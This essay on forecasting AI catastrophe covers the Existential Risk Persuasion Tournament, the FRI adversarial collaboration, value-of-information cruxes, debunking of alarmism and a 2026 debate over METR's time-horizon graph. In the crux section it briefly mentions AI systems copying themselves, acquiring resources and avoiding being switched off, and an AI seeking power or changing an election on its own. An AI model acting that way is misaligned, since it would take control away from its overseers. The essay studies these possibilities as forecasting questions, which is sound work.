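The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team said in its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that questions would cover the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts and reasons with teammates and revised both.

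Participants could not wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions of the others were most accurate earned the highest scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), bonuses went to people who scored well on this and wrote persuasive reasons.

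The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every kind of risk. Counting all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 6% and 1%. On AI, the institute and Rose Hadshar give these medians:

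| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times as high after it. The two groups also often agreed about AI in the short run, and the institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*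 that they were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Another result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from their views on AI. Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. These threats work in very different ways, so a view about any one technology is less likely to explain the pattern.

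Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Higher reciprocal scores don't necessarily mean these forecasts are better. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

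### Why so few people changed their minds

Hardly anyone in the tournament changed their forecasts, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will ever prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

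The lack of movement is weak evidence for this explanation, because two people with different priors can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still disagree widely. The overestimates are better evidence, because anyone could check whether the participants were wrong about each other's opinions. But the overestimates concern only one side, and misjudging what others think is a different mistake from misjudging the risk.

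Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often getting feedback more than a week later, after forgetting the reasoning behind the forecast. This person had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another doubted that written comment threads could change minds on such complicated subjects and had wanted calls instead. A third wondered whether dividing people into teams had made them stubborn.

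A commenter also reported that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. So we can't infer from the tournament what AI experts in general believe. The tournament also didn't settle an objection that the blogger Scott Alexander raised at the time. Many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, he said, and a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions might not have been enough to absorb them.

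### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute designed its next project partly to answer that objection. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023 and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

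The organisers recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

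The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. Between calls they argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
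|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this slight convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the growing response to AI from governments and the public in the weeks after the release of the language model GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning about the base rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell, so they did not move in any clear direction.

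Scientists in adversarial collaborations rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But scientists can usually run an experiment together, whereas the 22 forecasters could only exchange arguments and predictions, mostly about events that were years away.

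Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. The sceptics had to read essays by Karnofsky, who had been Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. These connections would be more troubling if the sceptics had ended up alarmed. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% can't be used to estimate how divided experts or forecasters are as a whole.

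### Had they misunderstood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. At the end they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched that group's own arguments. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem.

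The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned participants' argument when they listed their opponents' best arguments. Each side thought the other's conclusion depended on a long chain of conditions. This is the same dispute as the one over Carlsmith's multiplied premises, except that here the two sides disagree about which outcome requires multiplying the probabilities of many conditions.

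Rosenberg and colleagues call the summaries moderate evidence against misunderstanding. A person can repeat an argument correctly without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had missed their point.

A survey of AI experts seems to favour the opposite explanation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% while another AI researcher, Yann LeCun, puts it at effectively zero. Field found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. He also found two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes as people who see AI as a controllable tool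 and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

Field's result doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who find the idea silly, so the same pattern could appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

The adversarial collaboration can't settle the matter. Its sceptics studied the arguments at length and barely changed their forecasts, but they were in the project because they still gave a figure below 1% after the tournament. Anyone the arguments had persuaded during the tournament could no longer join as a sceptic. We therefore learn from the project that more explanation won't persuade people who have heard the case and rejected it, but much less about how a machine-learning engineer who has never heard it would respond.

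### How to measure a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked whether the two sides disagreed about the near future. If so, some event by 2030 might show who was right. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

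A good crux has to be both uncertain and important. Value of information combines the two, by measuring how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives a certain event a 20% chance. If it happens, the estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two outcomes have to average out to the present estimate, and they do:

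*0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%*

To turn this into a single number, we need a measure of uncertainty. The researchers chose a logarithmic one because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. Their published values match a standard measure called entropy. For a probability *p* it is:

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, where a person is most uncertain, and zero at 0% and 100%. At 25% it is 0.811 bits. It would be 0.335 bits if the event happened and 0.878 bits if it didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.769 bits. The value of information is the difference between 0.811 and 0.769, or 0.042 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would remove all 0.811 bits, so resolving this crux would provide about 5% as much information.

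For half or more of the concerned participants, the best question in the whole set was worth at least that much. For the sceptics, the corresponding figure was nearly 10%. These percentages depend on the measure. In the worked example, the crux would move the person's estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average and a crystal ball would move it by 37.5, so the crux would be worth 20% of a crystal ball if we measured value by the average change in percentage points.

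Value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would move to about 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree now only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree by 2030 whether or not it happens. Other answers can inform both people without bringing them closer together, and if an answer would drive them further apart, the value is negative.

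### What the two sides were waiting to see

Nobody found a question like Alice and Bob's. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

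The table shows the median forecasts for this question and four others. For comparison, the concerned group's median forecast for the risk of catastrophe started at 25%, and the sceptics' started at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
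| METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

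A positive finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics had little room to answer differently, because someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. A 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People with extreme probability estimates have to expect that most evidence will barely change them.

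Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it trusted. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among other superforecasters. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. We can't tell from these questions what that information would be.

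Some popular topics of public debate were not useful as cruxes. Whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group, nor did whether the government required testing of AI systems before release. Many participants didn't think faster growth had much to do with the risk, and some pointed out that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. With only 22 people, the order of most questions in the ranking could be due to chance, although the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top when the researchers allowed for this.

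The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce their disagreement much, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, since they are slightly further apart on the smaller question than on the larger one. But their case depends on agreeing about what each answer would mean. The sceptics and the concerned participants didn't agree on this, so learning the answers would do little to bring them closer. There may also be better questions that nobody in the project thought of.

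### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the more distant future and a wider range of harms. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

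Both groups also thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Some sceptics explained that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The institute says it doesn't fully understand why the sceptics expected such a long delay.

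The word "sceptic" is somewhat misleading. Most people would consider someone alarmed if they expected machines to overtake human thinking this century and gave a 30% chance to a disaster in the centuries after. But the researchers changed both the period and the list of harms, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each. Widening the definition of disaster wasn't enough by itself to produce agreement. When participants forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

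Some sceptics also thought the remaining difference shouldn't matter much for policy. One said governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the tournament, too, when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

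### Different pictures of how the world changes

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which less intelligent species often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups were using different reference classes, and in eight weeks of discussion neither found a reason to adopt the other's.

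The groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. Both gave a 5% chance that people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution by 2030. Such agreement would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, and would take notice if an AI system changed an election result by its own choice or if developers had to shut one down because it was seeking power.

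Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference in worldview at all. One objected that the concerned participants might accept long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that they had little choice. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the record, while someone who expects a break from it has to explain how that would happen, which takes several steps. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In this reader's view, an argument that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough.

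That last point would be stronger if the sceptics had earned their records on similar questions. They mostly forecast events less than two years away, which seldom require long theoretical arguments. The special-pleading objection is easier to test. Researchers could repeat the project on a subject such as climate technology and see whether the same people still trusted long arguments. The institute lists such a test among its ideas for future research.

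### How much depends on the wording

The participants' numbers in all of these results may not reflect what they believe, because people's answers to such questions can depend heavily on how the questions are asked. As part of its work on the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, a gap as large as that between 1% and 1 in 100 million.

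The reader suspected a percentage scale makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, and odds remind them of lotteries. Someone else thought the examples of very rare events shown with the question could have had a larger effect than the format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. A tenfold shift, for example, would be larger than the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

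Forecast dates can also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the medians were decades apart.

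The adversarial collaboration contains a smaller example among people who had thought hard about the subject. Its organisers asked the METR question twice with very slightly different wording, once as a ten-minute forecast and once as a forecast that took about an hour. The concerned group's median chance that a testing group would find the dangerous abilities was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The sceptics' median stayed at 1%, but their estimate of the risk if the abilities were found rose from 0.25% to 1%. The extra time may have mattered more than the wording, but the concerned group's median still moved by 15 percentage points, three times as far as its median for the catastrophe itself moved in eight weeks of argument.

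## Does it count against a forecast that it sounds absurd or alarmist?

When months of argument change hardly anyone's forecast, each side may suspect that the other side's forecasts come from feelings rather than evidence. Sceptics accuse worried people of panicking, and are accused of complacency in return. These accusations can mean several things. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic within twenty years and lies awake over it, and a friend tells her that she is overreacting. He may mean that the chance is really 0.1%, that 5% is right but no reason to lose sleep, or that she arrived at 5% only because she was frightened.

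Only the claim that the chance is 0.1% contradicts her forecast of 5%. Even if 5% is exactly right, she could be more upset than that chance warrants, or not upset enough. Learning that fear caused her belief gives us no evidence about viruses, so it should change our own forecast only if we had been relying on her judgement.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. A daydream is a poor reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists had other ways to test the idea, and it turned out to be correct.

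The origin of a belief matters more when a person has no other reason for it. Suppose a driver thinks her tank is nearly empty because of the fuel gauge, then learns that the needle has been stuck on "empty" for weeks. She has lost her reason to think the tank is nearly empty, but she hasn't learned that it is full, so she should go back to whatever she would have guessed without a gauge.

This is a debunking argument. Guy Kahane gives the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011): the process that explains why a person holds a belief does not track the truth, so the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. Under Bayes' rule, a reaction that people would have just as often if the forecast were false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged. Debunking someone's fear therefore can't lower a forecast's probability below what the rest of the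 evidence supports. If the woman who lies awake also has data on laboratory accidents and the falling cost of making DNA, her friend has to answer that evidence too.

He also has to show that she would have been afraid regardless of the evidence. A virologist who becomes frightened after seeing the results of her own experiment is responding to evidence, and she would probably have been less afraid if the results had been reassuring.

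### Misleading fear and misleading calm

Fear does sometimes raise people's estimates of a danger for reasons unrelated to that danger. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who had just read a short newspaper story about a tragic event gave higher estimates of how common other dangers were, even unrelated ones. A happy story lowered the estimates. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for judging how risky something is partly by how good or bad it makes us feel. In an experiment they published in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks as lower, although they had read nothing about the risks.

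A general mood of this kind could help explain why participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also gave high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. But people who had concluded for good reasons that modern societies are fragile would also give high estimates for all three, so the pattern alone doesn't discredit anyone's forecast.

Frightened people may also pay little attention to how likely a danger is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in a 2002 article of that name, which discusses an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical chance of a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the penalty was instead the loss of $20, the median answers were $1 and $18.

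This experiment shows that people's worry can be badly out of proportion to a probability they know. It doesn't show that fear inflates estimates, because the researchers told the participants the probabilities. So it could support the friend who thinks 5% is no reason to lose sleep, but not the friend who thinks the true figure is 0.1%.

Feeling calm can be just as misleading as feeling alarmed. Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that college students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to have an early heart attack or a divorce, a tendency psychologists call optimism bias. Disaster researchers use the term "normalcy bias" for assuming that things will go on as usual even when a disaster has begun. On 11 September 2001, for example, many people in the World Trade Center gathered their belongings or made phone calls before they left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded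 MIRI, has written about an absurdity heuristic, by which people treat anything very unlike their experience as impossible.

A critic can use these findings to explain away a sceptic's doubts, just as others explain away people's fears. Someone who has lived only in peaceful, stable times will feel that next year will resemble this one whether or not a catastrophe is coming. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, blames "exponential blindness" for people's repeated underestimates of AI progress. That may be true of many people, but it doesn't refute a sceptic who has looked at the growth and given reasons to think it will slow down, just as a charge of "panic" doesn't refute the virologist. Weinstein's students were also judging their own lives, and people who are too hopeful about their own marriages might not be too hopeful about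 civilisation.

### How much an absurd sound should count

Even an unreliable reaction can provide some evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of false forecasts of drastic change sound absurd at first, and 60% of true ones do. Someone gives such a forecast a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, before considering how it sounds. If it sounds absurd, the likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so the odds fall to 0.75:9 and the probability to about 7.7%. If it sounds sensible, the ratio is 40/20, or 2, and the probability rises to about 18%.

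Sounding absurd counts for little against a forecast of drastic change, because true forecasts of drastic change often sound absurd too. It deserves far more weight for other kinds of claims. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone demanding to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. We can dismiss this at once, because true claims about who will be president almost never sound like that. If only 8% of true forecasts of drastic change sounded absurd, hearing one that did would lower a credence of 10% to about 1%.

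An alarming tone is probably even weaker evidence against a forecast than an absurd one. An accurate description of a great danger will sound alarming, so it is hard to tell true warnings from false ones by their tone. And someone who gave the forecast a starting probability of 10% because drastic change is rare has already allowed for much of what makes it sound strange.

### Four famous cases

Nobody has measured the real figures that would replace 80% and 60%. People instead argue from famous examples, and they can find one to support any conclusion.

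| | It happened | It has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | Useful energy from the atomic nucleus | Machines that build things molecule by molecule |
| Experts feared it | Damage to the ozone layer | Famines that kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s |

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Scientists discovered nuclear fission five years later, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942. People often cite Rutherford as an expert who dismissed an idea too soon, though what he meant is disputed. He was discussing the bombardment of atoms with particles such as protons, and he was right that this method used far more energy than it released. John Jenkin, in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), adds that Rutherford had privately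 advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. He may have doubted the known method without ruling out others.

The ozone case is also more complicated than the table shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Many scientists were alarmed, while the companies that made the gases attacked the theory as speculation. By the early 1980s, official American estimates of the eventual loss had fallen to a few percent. Then in 1985 British researchers reported that close to half the ozone over their Antarctic stations was disappearing every spring. The forecasts had left out the chemical reactions responsible. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, which prevented the worst of the damage. If they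 had acted ten years earlier, people might now remember the warning as a false alarm.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes anyone launched. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and farmers in Asia greatly increased their harvests with new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich can't defend his forecast by claiming that his warning prevented the deaths, because he had said that no programme could prevent them.

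In the fourth case, a scientist combined a technical objection with a charge of alarmism. K. Eric Drexler had forecast "assemblers", tiny machines that would build products by guiding molecules into place, and had warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied in 2001 that an assembler could not work because its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. In a published exchange two years later, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that cells already build molecules with enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley asked how such machinery could make anything that can't be made in water, and complained that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children".

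Drexler's forecast could have frightened children and still been right about the chemistry. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, which fits Smalley's view that one can't be built. But Drexler's forecast had no firm deadline, so we can't yet say it failed.

The table therefore doesn't show how often people are right to dismiss a forecast. For that, we would need to know how many forecasts belong in each of its four cells, including the thousands of forgotten ones, but we mostly remember those that make good stories. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts dismissed 1,000 forecasts of drastic change and 20 came true. If writers keep retelling 10 of those 20, and only 10 of the 980 that failed, a reader will conclude that experts who dismiss such forecasts are wrong half the time, when they were wrong only 2% of the time. To avoid this, researchers have to gather forecasts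 without regard to how they turned out and score them all, as a few have done for past futurists.

### Technology panics

Critics who call a forecast alarmist often have many past alarms in mind. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* notes that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, and that in 1565 Conrad Gessner complained that printing bombarded people with information. *Social media and moral panics* includes alarms about penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian crime stories), pinball machines, comic books and violent videos.

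Amy Orben, a psychologist, explains in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) why this keeps happening. A new technology spreads among the young, parents and commentators worry, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have carried over little theory from their work on the previous technology. By the time they have useful evidence, the public has begun to worry about something newer. Orben partly blames her own field. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychologists could become accomplices in the cycle. It similarly criticizes talk of a mental health crisis during the Covid-19 pandemic, although research suggested that most people are resilient even under heavy stress.

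The list seems to support a debunking argument. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have had personal experience of it. If people fear whatever is new to them, harmful or not, their fear is weak evidence of harm. But personal experience could also be how people learn that a technology is harmless. And if familiarity alone makes people relax about technologies, it would also make them relax about harmful ones, as drivers did for decades with leaded petrol. In that case, we should distrust their calm about old technologies as much as their fear of new ones.

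A worry that faded wasn't necessarily mistaken, either. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some present concerns about AI may subside in the same way. People did get used to cameras, but perhaps partly because the law had changed. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who complained about "instantaneous photographs" in 1890, helped to create a legal right to privacy. Orben criticizes researchers for repeatedly failing to find out in time whether a fear is justified, but that failure doesn't show that the fear was unjustified.

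Most items on the list are also worries about children's minds and morals. They make a reasonable reference class for a claim that chatbots will ruin teenagers' concentration, but a poor one for a claim about a new virus or the ozone layer. People rarely call a fear a panic once it has proved correct, so a list of panics will consist almost entirely of mistaken fears.

### When the gut lags behind

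Carlsmith worries about the opposite error, in which people accept that something is coming but don't feel it until they see it. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no particular reason to think progress would stall. Yet when he tried the new models of 2022 and 2023, he felt as if he had learned something. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing the trenches will be horrible, but grasp what that means only when they get there.

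This matters for forecasts because feelings can affect the numbers people give. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone is 80% confident that a future AI model will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their credence today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

*0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%*

But the model is far away and hard to picture, so they might say 20% when they would say 50% after seeing it. The same calculation then gives only 18%. When the model arrives, they will jump to 50%, even though they had thought all along that it would probably turn out like this.

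Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In his 2021 report, he gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be possible by 2070 and about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Together, these figures imply that once such systems were possible, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he raised his estimate.

A person can become steadily more worried without making a mistake, as Carlsmith shows with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. You should expect to see no sign, and your estimate should then rise to 10%, but no higher. If it jumps to 50%, either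 you have noticed something new or one of your numbers was wrong.

We can't tell from the arithmetic which estimate was wrong. Carlsmith concedes that someone with a phobia of flying will give a much higher chance of a crash once on board, and should not raise their estimate in advance to match. He calls it a judgement call whether to trust the earlier or the later self, but generally trusts the later one because it will have more data. That is a good reason when the later self does know more, but Johnson and Tversky's readers raised their estimates after reading only a vivid story. A nervous passenger can check the feeling against accident statistics, but nobody has such statistics for advanced AI.

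Carlsmith applies his rule to worried people too. He recalls hearing a worried person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Anyone who would become more worried after a frightening demonstration has to become at least slightly less worried if the demonstration never comes.

### Marcus and the time-horizon graph

In May 2026, Gary Marcus accused people of panicking after the testing group METR updated its best-known graph. The graph shows each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had reached a time horizon of about sixteen hours, and many people on social media reacted with alarm.

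In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mostly addresses the evidence rather than the emotion. He objects that success half the time is a low standard for systems whose main weakness is unreliability, and that the graph covers software tasks, not general intelligence. He also accuses people who extend the curve of the "trillion pound baby fallacy", which is to assume that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doubling it and be absurdly heavy by college age.

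One of the main contributors to the original study had already accepted much of this. In January, he warned in METR (2026) that a time horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over tasks of that length. For tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A 99% horizon can't be measured yet, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, and the original study had about 170 in total.

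But he argued that the slope of the trend matters more than any single point on it, and over the long run the time horizon had doubled every six or seven months. If a stricter standard of success cut every horizon to an eighth, AI systems would reach a given task length three doublings later, a delay of less than two years. Marcus himself notes that METR's curve for 80% success has the same general shape as the one for 50%. But the argument from the slope is weaker than this similarity suggests, because METR calculates both horizons from the same simple fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. Nobody knows how quickly reliability is improving at 99%, either.

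Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which doesn't mention Marcus, has the best answer to the baby example. Every exponential trend ends, but knowing this doesn't tell us when. For years, the United Nations wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters wrongly predicted the same for growth in solar power. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's graph, and the next AI model's result was well above that curve.

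The essay recommends that people who don't understand what drives a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, that means about seven more years. In the simplest version of this rule, the chance that a seven-year-old trend reaches a total age of *t* years is 7/*t*, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

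The essay's three examples are also anecdotes, chosen because the forecasters predicted the end of a trend too early. Its main point still holds, though. We know that a baby will stop doubling because we have seen other babies grow up, and there is no such reference class for AI. Marcus does name some possible limits, including shortages of energy and chips, and the difficulty of checking answers outside fields like coding and mathematics. To turn these into a forecast, he would have to estimate when they will start to slow progress. The timing matters a great deal. The METR author points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, a single assumption about how the doublings speed up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

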